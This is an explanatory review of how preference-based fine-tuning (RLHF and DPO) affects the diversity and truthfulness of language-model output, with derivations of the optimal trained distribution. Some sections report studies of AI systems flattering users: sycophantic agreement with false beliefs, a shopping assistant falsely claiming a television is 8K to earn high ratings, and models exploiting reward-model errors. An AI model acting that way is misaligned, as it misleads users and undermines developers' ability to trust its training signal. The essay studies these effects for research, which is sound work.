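# Long-term effects of preference-based fine-tuning on the quality and diversity of language model output

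## How models are trained on preferences, and what "over time" can mean

Preference-based fine-tuning is the training of a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer. Developers use it in turning a program that continues text into an assistant such as ChatGPT, and on its own terms it works. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, out of its text predictor GPT-3. The people OpenAI hired to compare the two chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. (InstructGPT had also learned to imitate good example answers, so not all of that gain belongs to the preference step.)

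Most preference data records immediate approval, a judgement someone makes on reading an answer, so it can miss problems that appear later. A reader may enjoy a story once but be bored by the tenth version, or approve of reassuring advice that turns out badly a month later. The question is whether preference training gradually makes a model's answers less varied, creative, surprising and truthful. Testing this requires knowing how the training works, how researchers measure variety, and over what period the decline is supposed to happen.

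### From text predictor to assistant

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prompted their models to write a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, will continue this prompt the way similar text tends to continue. It may write the story, or it may write a second exercise, as if the prompt came from a worksheet.

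Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes that. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. After SFT, the model reliably writes a story when asked for one, but imitation doesn't train it to distinguish a good story from a passable one.

The developer samples several stories from the SFT model and asks a rater which they prefer. For example, the rater might prefer story A, in which Dr. Amelia nurses her father back to health, to story B, in which a surgeon finds out that his sister forged his diploma. Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank four to nine answers to each request, which yields 6 to 36 such pairs.

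Next comes the reward model, which predicts, as a number, how much people will like an answer. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that puts out a single score. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $e$ is the constant 2.718..., and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so an answer that scores one point more than the other always has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

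The fitted gap does not distinguish near-indifference from strong disagreement. If 60% of raters choose A, the gap is about 0.4 points, whether everybody was nearly indifferent or 60% loved the story and 40% hated it. Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues report 37% disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of preferences, though they add that much of it is probably noise.

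In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Together with the reward model this makes up RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

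$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to request $x$. $D$ is the collection of requests, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and the model's own answers to them. $r_\phi$ is the reward model, whose parameters $\phi$ stay fixed during this step. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the SFT model that training started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

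For a single answer the charge is $\beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. If training has made the Amelia story a hundred times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 4.6. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the charge comes to somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5 points of reward. Against a story that raters like a full point better, that isn't much. (Reward models differ in scale, so the same $\beta$ can be strict in one study and lax in another.)

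*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the model's answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores can be trusted. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents the penalty as typical of RLHF and gives the second reason, because a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Whether the penalty deters collapse is disputed, and the answer depends on the objective's optimal solution, which a later section works out.

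Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the objective above lets one write the reward in terms of the tuned and reference models' own probabilities. Put that expression into Bradley-Terry and the separate reward model drops out. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from each recorded pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

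$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's probability for story A rises relative to its probability for story B, with each measured against its starting value. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order affect training most. In practice, standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores new answers that the model writes as it changes.

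Current recipes mix these parts, and a stage's name can be misleading about whether it trains on preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines Olmo 3, a family of openly released models. The main Olmo 3 versions go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Those rewards come from an automatic check of correctness, so the reinforcement learning stage is not preference training. Comparing only the first model with the last therefore can't isolate the effect of preference training.

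### Where the preferences come from

The formulas are indifferent to who made the choice, but the choice means something different in each case.

Paid annotators are the classic source of preference data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, screened them with a test and wrote them detailed instructions. The contractors were paid to read carefully, but Ouyang and colleagues point out that they had not written the requests, so their guesses about what users wanted may be wrong.

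Users know what they wanted from an answer, and they can rate it thumbs-up or thumbs-down with one click. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using these ratings as one of several reward signals in training ChatGPT (a later section covers the results). The ratings come only from people who bother to click, and each applies to a single answer, so they don't directly fit the Bradley-Terry model, which is based on comparisons. Some products collect comparisons by showing a user two answers side by side and asking which is better.

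Whether users keep writing or return the next day can indirectly indicate that the answers were good, although people also keep writing when an answer didn't help. OpenAI lists usage patterns, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, among the measures it looks at when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users. Used this way, the signal isn't part of the reward formula, but it helps decide which model is released, which also selects for what users like.

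Finally, the judge can be another AI. Rafailov and colleagues describe methods in which a language model labels the pairs and people only write the rubric. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a reasoning trace, the DPO data includes pairs judged by GPT models. AI labels are cheap and consistent, but they are still based only on the two texts, and a judge trained on human ratings will tend to favor what the raters approved of on first reading.

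A hindsight rating is a judgement that someone gives after seeing what followed from an answer. Continued conversation unfolds over time, but it is not a hindsight rating. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this difference early, when they asked raters to mark answers as potentially harmful. They stopped because the task required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

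### Measuring how much answers differ

Output diversity is how much answers to the same request differ, whether they come from one model or several. Researchers usually measure it by giving a model the same request many times and calculating a diversity score from the answers.

The oldest of the common diversity measures are distinct-1 and distinct-2, which Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They divide the number of different words, or different two-word sequences, by the total number of words generated. The paper's own examples show that distinct-1 can score two wordings of one non-answer higher than two different answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot its name twice. If it replies "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", six of the seven words are different and distinct-1 is 0.86. If it replies "My name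 is Robert" and "My name is John", five of the eight words are different and distinct-1 is 0.63.

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, checked this systematically. They had crowd workers write sets of replies to the same prompt. The wording varied in every set, but in some sets the content varied too, while in others every reply gave the same message. One single-message set answers someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes, and it contains "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Human judges could tell the two kinds of set apart, but measures based on word sequences did badly at it.

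Measures based on sentence embeddings capture differences in meaning better than measures of wording do. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest measure of diversity based on embeddings is the average distance between all pairs of answers. Its results can differ widely from those of a wording measure. On a creative-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning version, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at the wording measure would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse. These changes reflect all the training stages combined.

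The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turns the same information into a count. One chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical answers and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones, fills a table $K$ with the similarities between all $n$ answers, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$, which sum to one. Then

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

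The Vendi score runs from 1, when all answers are the same, to $n$, when no two are alike, so one can read it as the effective number of different answers. Suppose a model writes sixteen doctor stories. If eight have one plot and eight have another, and the two plots have nothing in common, the score is 2. If fifteen share a plot and one differs, it is about 1.3. Going from four equally common plots to eight doubles the Vendi score but raises the average distance between stories only from 0.80 to 0.93.

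Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 embedding-based measures reflect how many categories a set of texts covers, how evenly it covers them, and how far apart the categories are. No measure captured all three perfectly on real text. The researchers advise against the popular average pairwise distance, and as a single all-purpose measure they rank graph entropy first and the Vendi score second. However, their test sets held 10,000 sentences each, while most studies of chat models look at a handful of answers to one prompt, so the ranking may not apply to those studies.

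Random sentences look diverse, so *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) warns against judging diversity without quality. Measured diversity also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model picks unlikely words. Slocum and colleagues noticed that their DPO model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced a Dr. Amari, but also a story that broke down into fragments of computer code. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, which keeps the comparison fair in one sense, but the recommended setting for the base model was 1.0.

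### Three meanings of "over time"

Claims that preference training does damage "over time" can refer to at least three different clocks.

The first timescale is the weeks over which one person uses a model. The model may stay the same while the user changes, as the novelty effect (the part of a reaction that exists only because something is new) fades and habituation (a weakening reaction to the same thing repeated) sets in. A user may not notice diversity collapse, a large fall in output diversity after training. Someone who asks for a single story about a doctor can't tell that thousands of other people also got one about Dr. Amelia. Conversely, a user can tire of a model whose output is as varied as ever. Studies of real products are harder to interpret because the model often changes too. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new post-training,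 so a person who grew bored or delighted over that year was responding to several models.

The second meaning of "over time" is repeated rounds of training. After one pass, the developer can collect new choices on the improved model's answers, fit a new reward model and train again. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both describe their methods as repeatable in this way, but InstructGPT is closer to a single round than to many, because most of its comparisons came from SFT models and only some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The changes that accumulate over many rounds depend on details such as which reference model the KL penalty uses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty in each round measures distance from the previous round's model instead of from the first one. Each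 step may then be small while the total distance from the starting point grows unpenalized. A study of one long round provides little evidence about that case, and neither kind of study measures whether users get bored.

The third meaning of "over time" is across model generations. A new generation brings a new base model, new example answers, new raters and often new kinds of reward, all at once. Models can also pick up habits from earlier models by imitation. The SFT examples for one version of Olmo 3 came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had been through preference training of their own, so Olmo could have picked up their habits even if its developers had skipped DPO. Finding that a newer model's output is less varied than an older one's therefore doesn't show which change was responsible. Identifying the cause requires copies of the model saved after each stage of training,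 which few companies release.

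## Three views of immediate approval as a training target

Hardly anyone disputes that preference training makes answers more pleasing on first reading, but researchers disagree about what else it does when immediate approval is the target. Some think approval is the wrong thing to maximize (the optimization view). Others think the model already had the habits blamed on preference training (the inheritance view), or that preferences are a sound guide but developers collect them too early (the timing view). Most researchers argue for only one or two of a view's premises, and some of the best evidence for a view comes from people who might reject its conclusion.

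### The optimization view

This argument is partly about variety and partly about truth.

1. Raters disagree about answers, often because more than one answer is good.
2. Training on their choices doesn't reproduce the disagreement. It gives the most approved answer far more than its share.
3. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects a mistake, and the reward model picks this up.
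4. Training shifts the model towards whatever is common among high-scoring answers, good or bad.

So a developer who optimizes harder for approval gets a narrower model and, wherever raters lean towards agreement, a less truthful one.

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the loss of variety with a multiple-choice question on the best way to reduce income inequality. In their example, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model answers "minimum wage" 99% of the time, it matches the majority, but nobody would guess from its answers that almost half the public disagrees. They prove that the standard objective pushes models in this direction, and they attribute this to the KL penalty. The penalty has a single weight, β, which controls both how closely the model must follow the reference model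 and how strongly training rewards varied answers. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from raters therefore also reduces variety.

They extend the argument to matters of taste, such as two synonyms that a reader barely distinguishes. The argument works there because raters rarely split exactly evenly, and a small β magnifies a slight preference. If raters did split evenly, the objective would leave both words as likely as they were before.

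The part about truth comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and they study the case where the user has signalled a false belief. They show that training increases agreement with that belief if agreeing answers earn more reward than correcting ones, in a comparison that gives extra weight to the very highest scores. Raters may reward a false answer because agreement seems supportive or tactful, even when they know better, or because they share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. This is untested, but if true, it would count against thumbs-up ratings from users, who otherwise have the advantage of knowing what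 they meant to ask.

A better reward model would not solve this, because a model that accurately predicts biased raters' preferences is biased too. The objection therefore applies even when the engineering is careful.

However, the same pressure makes a model more truthful where corrections score higher than agreement. When Shapira and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of several answers from an SFT model, agreement rose or fell as expected from the scores. Training also has little to amplify if a model almost never endorses a falsehood to begin with. More optimization therefore makes a model less truthful only where raters prefer agreement to correction, and how often they do is an empirical question.

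### The inheritance view

Chat models asked for a metaphor about time often say that time is a river. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated where such habits come from by comparing versions of the same models saved after SFT, after DPO and after training on verifiable rewards. The answers were already very similar after SFT, before any preference training. Base models also relied on a few common images when the prompt opened in the cheerful manner of an assistant. They conclude that the convergence is latent in the base model, and that later training reveals and amplifies it.

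From there one can build a defense of training on approval:

1. Most convergence is present before preference training starts.
2. Much of the variety that does disappear was error, such as rambling, misreadings of the request and plain mistakes.
3. In exchange, users get answers they like better.
4. Developers can detect the remaining side effects and correct for them.

On this argument, preference training is worth keeping, and anyone who wants more varied output should look mainly at earlier training.

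Fortier and her colleagues would not agree with all of that. They regard uniform output as a problem for society and conclude that fixes applied after pretraining may not be enough. They address whether the lost variety was error only in passing, noting that work by Alexander Shypula and others complicates the usual account because preference-tuned models can beat base and SFT models on diversity when quality is also considered. Slocum and colleagues are in the opposing camp, but they concede that where raters disagree through random error, siding with the majority works like taking a vote and can improve the model.

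The evidence for the inheritance argument doesn't fully rule out an effect of preference training. Olmo 3, one of the model families compared, was trained during SFT partly on answers from preference-trained models, so some of the convergence at that stage could come indirectly from preference training. The tests on base models only partly address this problem, because recent pretraining data also contains text from chat models. Fortier and colleagues suggest that such text may be why one base model, Qwen3, converged with less prompting than the others.

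*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account in support of the claim that developers can contain the side effects. It describes how a team at Meta repeatedly retrained its social chat model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team assumed that optimization would favor superficial features, so it compared preferred and rejected answers for differences in length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases such as "I feel like", and checked whether any of these jumped after a particular stage of training. Annotators also flagged templated responses, which repeat patterns across answers or conversations. After one version scored unusually well with the reward model but disappointed users, the team began to treat a very high reward score as a warning.

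This is good evidence that a team can control faults it measures. But the team was aiming to increase engagement, and its tests compared successive models over one week each. It was not targeting truthfulness or the range of ideas across users, and a decline in something nobody tracks can continue for many versions. A week is also a short time for detecting whether people tire of a model or regret its advice.

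### The timing view

The third camp has no quarrel with preferences as such.

1. What matters is whether an answer served the person, and that person is usually a good judge of it.
2. Someone who judges an answer on first reading has to guess how it will wear with repetition and what will follow from acting on it.
3. These guesses err in predictable directions, towards charm and towards good news.
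4. A model trained on the guesses learns to influence them.

Developers should therefore keep learning from people's preferences, but ask for them later.

The case about repetition rests on *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers use psychology's distinction between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to continue it. The two usually move together but can diverge, as in addiction. In a month-long randomized trial, people talked with versions of a model that had been made more or less eager to form a relationship. Over time, they found the eager versions less appealing but showed more signs of attachment to them, and they came to like the less eager versions more. Kirk and colleagues infer that preferences from single interactions, the kind most training uses,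 overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behavior in the long run.

That inference goes beyond the trial, which altered the behavior of one already trained model and did not train any model on approval. The inference is also limited because ratings of helpfulness stayed fairly stable over the month, so first impressions may be a decent guide to usefulness even if they mislead about charm.

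*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the value of advice lies in what happens once someone acts on it. An immediate rating can only record what the rater expects to happen, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution. The customer is pleased and rates the conversation highly, but is disappointed when the television arrives. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for raising the customer's hopes. If the customer learns the true resolution before rating, the false claim is no longer rewarded.

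A simulated outcome can work as well as a real one if the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. Liang and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on immediate and on hindsight ratings, using AI stand-ins for the customers. The models trained on hindsight ratings also did better in a study with human participants. A television's resolution is easy to check, but someone who took a chatbot's advice about a marriage never sees how the other choice would have gone, and may not be much better able to judge the advice a year later. The researchers expect simple simulations to fall short when the chain of cause and effect is long and complicated.

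### The proposal for a well-being mode

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the timing view to call on every AI provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that the provider optimizes and tests for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. The default assistant could stay as it is. They consider immediate preference a reasonable target for coding, summarizing and looking things up, where the user can judge success on the spot. They are concerned about advice on relationships, moral questions, habits and hard decisions.

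They use "well-being" to mean how far a conversation supports someone's life over the longer run, not the person's mood when it ends. Hard exercise can contribute to well-being even when it hurts, and an evening of scrolling and snacks can feel good without contributing to it. They don't commit to any one philosophical theory of the good life.

Anderson and colleagues think we trust mentors and therapists because they will tell us things we don't want to hear. Training on approval, they argue, works against this. Raters who compare two replies tend to reward the more comforting one, and companies have an incentive to do the same because they want to retain users, so models learn to express sympathy by endorsing what users say. The outcomes that could correct this, such as regret or progress towards a goal, arrive late and are hard to trace to any one reply. Reinforcement learning researchers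 call this the credit-assignment problem, and in practice training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

A user might keep asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who doesn't write back. "They're probably just busy" is a fine reply once, but repeating it every few days for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. No rater who sees a single exchange would mark the reply down, and tests of single conversations miss this kind of harm for the same reason.

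Anderson and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a training target has to decide over what period to measure well-being, whose interests count and what role the assistant should play. Training on approval defaults to the current turn, the current user and compliance. Anderson and colleagues would instead measure delayed outcomes, judge whole conversations, and set limits on harm to other people and to the facts a society shares. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach would have to base its objections on evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could always overrule it.

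They list three possible sources for the training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes people care about. A developer could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use the prediction as a reward. The most expensive option is to collect outcomes over time and directly prefer the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity. Users who agree would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Providers would rerun the same tests after every major update and disclose what each mode optimizes for.

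Anderson and colleagues reply to four objections:

- General-purpose preference training may be the best default, because most people don't want a moralizing assistant. They agree that it can remain the default, which is why their mode is opt-in.
- Long-term outcomes may be too noisy to train on and too private to collect. They grant the difficulty and ask for minimal, voluntary data collection, adding that today's engagement metrics also shape people's lives, without any audit.
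- A company that optimizes for well-being imposes its own idea of well-being. Their safeguards are choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule, though they admit that labels and defaults can still steer people.
- Changes to the product might be enough, with no change to training. They expect a model trained for approval to keep working against whatever the designers build around it.

The reply about noise is the weakest of these. Showing that engagement is a bad target doesn't show that sparse reports of regret would be a workable one, and the paper offers no trained model as proof. Making the mode opt-in is also a problem. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users whose delusions grew over weeks of agreeable conversation, and someone in that state seems unlikely to ask for a coach, or to keep one that disagrees. Users who can leave the mode whenever it displeases them are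 still acting on immediate approval, and a company that tracks retention will notice. The press reports also can't establish that preference training caused the agreement, because there is no similar model without that training to compare.

### Where the views are compatible

All three accounts can be true of the same sentence. A base model may favor "time is a river" because people have written it so often. SFT brings out this tendency, and preference training strengthens it because raters find the line pleasant. A user who liked the line at first then gets tired of it after seeing it repeatedly.

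The remedies, though, don't substitute for each other. A model trained on hindsight ratings with the usual objective would still concentrate on one answer, the one most people were glad of afterwards. An objective that preserves variety could produce a model that flatters people in many different ways if the ratings were first impressions. Monitoring like Meta's can accompany either change and track whatever the team decides to measure.

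### Where they part

1. Which stage causes the loss? If the optimization view is right, variety should fall substantially during preference training itself, and a different preference objective should preserve much of it. If the inheritance view is right, most of the fall comes earlier and changes to the preference step recover little. The timing view doesn't depend on the answer.

2. Does what is lost matter? Nobody misses nonsense, so the test is whether the number of different good answers falls. Even then people may disagree, because a loss that no single user notices can still matter across millions of them.

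3. Does truth suffer? Holders of the optimization view expect it to wherever raters reward agreement, and holders of the timing view wherever a false answer pleases before its consequences show. A defender of current practice can reply that raters often reward accuracy, in which case the same training helps.

4. Do effects accumulate? Repeated rounds of optimization could compound a small bias, or a team that watches for trouble could catch it between rounds.

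5. Does approval survive exposure? The timing view needs first judgements to differ from later ones in a consistent direction. If people who have used a model for months and seen the results still prefer the answers they preferred on day one, then collecting preferences later would add cost and change little. The optimization view would be untouched, since a model can lose variety while everyone who uses it stays content.

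## Why training on single answers favors the most approved one

If 60% of people prefer one story about a doctor and 40% prefer another, a model could in principle learn to write the first story 60% of the time. Standard preference training usually aims for a more lopsided split. How lopsided depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty, and can be calculated from the training objective.

### The distribution that training aims for

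Take a single request, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and writing it that way lets the two sums merge:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

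The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back gives an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$$

The first term does not depend on the model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the model's distribution is $\pi^*$. The optimal model therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. DPO has the same optimum.

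The rescaling cancels when one compares two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{[r(A)-r(B)]/\beta}$$

Suppose the SFT model writes stories A and B equally often and 60% of raters prefer A. Under Bradley-Terry, a perfectly fitted reward model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The odds of A over B at the optimum are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1 the model writes A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.5 the odds are 2.25 and A's share is 69%. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 and A's share is 98%.

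Slocum and colleagues prove the general version: if a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer to its one rival, its optimal probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$. The values of β they call typical, 0.01 to 0.1, raise that share to the 100th or the 10th power. With equal starting probabilities, the favorite's share comes out as follows:

| β | Raters split 51/49 | Raters split 60/40 | Raters split 80/20 |
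|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The result extends to more than two answers if preferences fit a Bradley-Terry-type model. In the question about income inequality, 20% of people choose job training, but a model at β = 0.1 would recommend it about once in 25,000 answers. The table also shows that Slocum and colleagues overstate their point about synonyms. At β = 0.1, a 51/49 split becomes only 60/40, and the less preferred word disappears only when β is near the bottom of their range.

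### Repetition that no rater sees

The reward scores one answer to one request, and the objective averages those scores, so what the user has read before doesn't affect the calculation. If story A scores 1 and story B scores 0.9, a model that always writes A gets an average reward of 1, and alternating between the two stories lowers the average to 0.95.

A reader who comes back can get more from a different answer the second time. Suppose she values A at 1 on first reading but only 0.5 on the second, because she knows how it ends, and values B at 0.9. Reading A twice is worth 1.5 to her, while reading A and then B is worth 1.9. A rater comparing the two will still correctly choose A, because the rater is reading it for the first time. More careful raters or a perfect reward model wouldn't change this, because the data contain only a request and two answers, not the answers the same person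 got last week.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Each is a competent start to a story. A rater comparing two of them might notice the resemblance but would still have to pick one, and the data would record only that choice.

Developers can collect some data on repetition. If raters see the earlier turns of a conversation, they can mark down a joke the second time it appears. Annotators can also flag templated responses, as they did for Meta's social chat model. But a new chat often doesn't include the user's earlier ones, and even a user's complete history wouldn't show that many other people also got a story about Elara.

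Only the KL penalty in the objective depends on how the model spreads probability across answers, and it is calculated over exact wordings. It counts two retellings of the Elara story in different words as different answers, just as it does two stories with different plots.

### When the objective is designed to collapse

Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of variety, but the optimum would be worse without it, because a model that maximized reward alone could put all its probability on the top-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and says the penalty only counteracts it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. But the proof only guarantees that every answer the reference model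 could give keeps a probability above zero. The story that 40% of raters prefer meets that guarantee with a probability of 2%, and would still meet it with one in a billion. Neither paper addresses Slocum and colleagues' complaint that a single weight has to serve two purposes.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the most general argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that the optimal distribution can be broad or narrow and identify the conditions for each, so the title overstates their result. They count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The ratio above shows two ways a distribution can fail that test.

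If rewards differ and β is small, the highest-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability. With a reward gap of 0.1 points and β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely, so the effect depends heavily on which β developers use and on the scale of their rewards.

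If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 for any β, and their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the reference model. A correct answer that was fifteen times rarer than another stays fifteen times rarer. This is usually the case with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns the same score. "Collapse" overstates the effect, because the objective preserves an imbalance that was already in the reference model, which is close to the inheritance view.

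When the rarer answer also scores higher, which one dominates depends on β, the weight on the KL penalty. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer with a reward of 1 is initially about one-seventh as likely as an answer with a reward of 0.75. The more common answer dominates when β is above about 0.13, and the higher-scoring one dominates when β is below that. They also show that measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction changes the optimum but tends to produce concentration under the same conditions, although this change is often suggested as a way to make a model cover all the good answers.

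They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to print either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model was already more likely to print before training, but a few settled on 2. The formula can't explain those few, since equal rewards should have left the odds unchanged. Presumably one number gained a lead by chance early in a run and training then reinforced it. If so, real training can produce less varied output than its own optimum would.

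One remedy raises the reward of each rare but good answer by just enough to cancel its low starting probability, so that all answers above a quality threshold are equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs printed 1 and 2 about equally often.

### If raters favor the familiar

Two equally good answers would be safe from all this if raters split evenly between them. Zhang and colleagues argue that they don't, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

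$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, the log-probability stands in for how typical the text is, α is the weight raters give to typicality, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Putting this reward into the optimal solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

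The algebra is correct because the reference probability already has an exponent of 1 and the bias adds α/β, so the total exponent is γ = 1 + α/β. On this account, preference training amplifies the reference model's existing tendencies, even between equally good answers. For example, if the reference model writes two equally good stories in a ratio of 60 to 40, γ = 2 moves the ratio to about 69 to 31.

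Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

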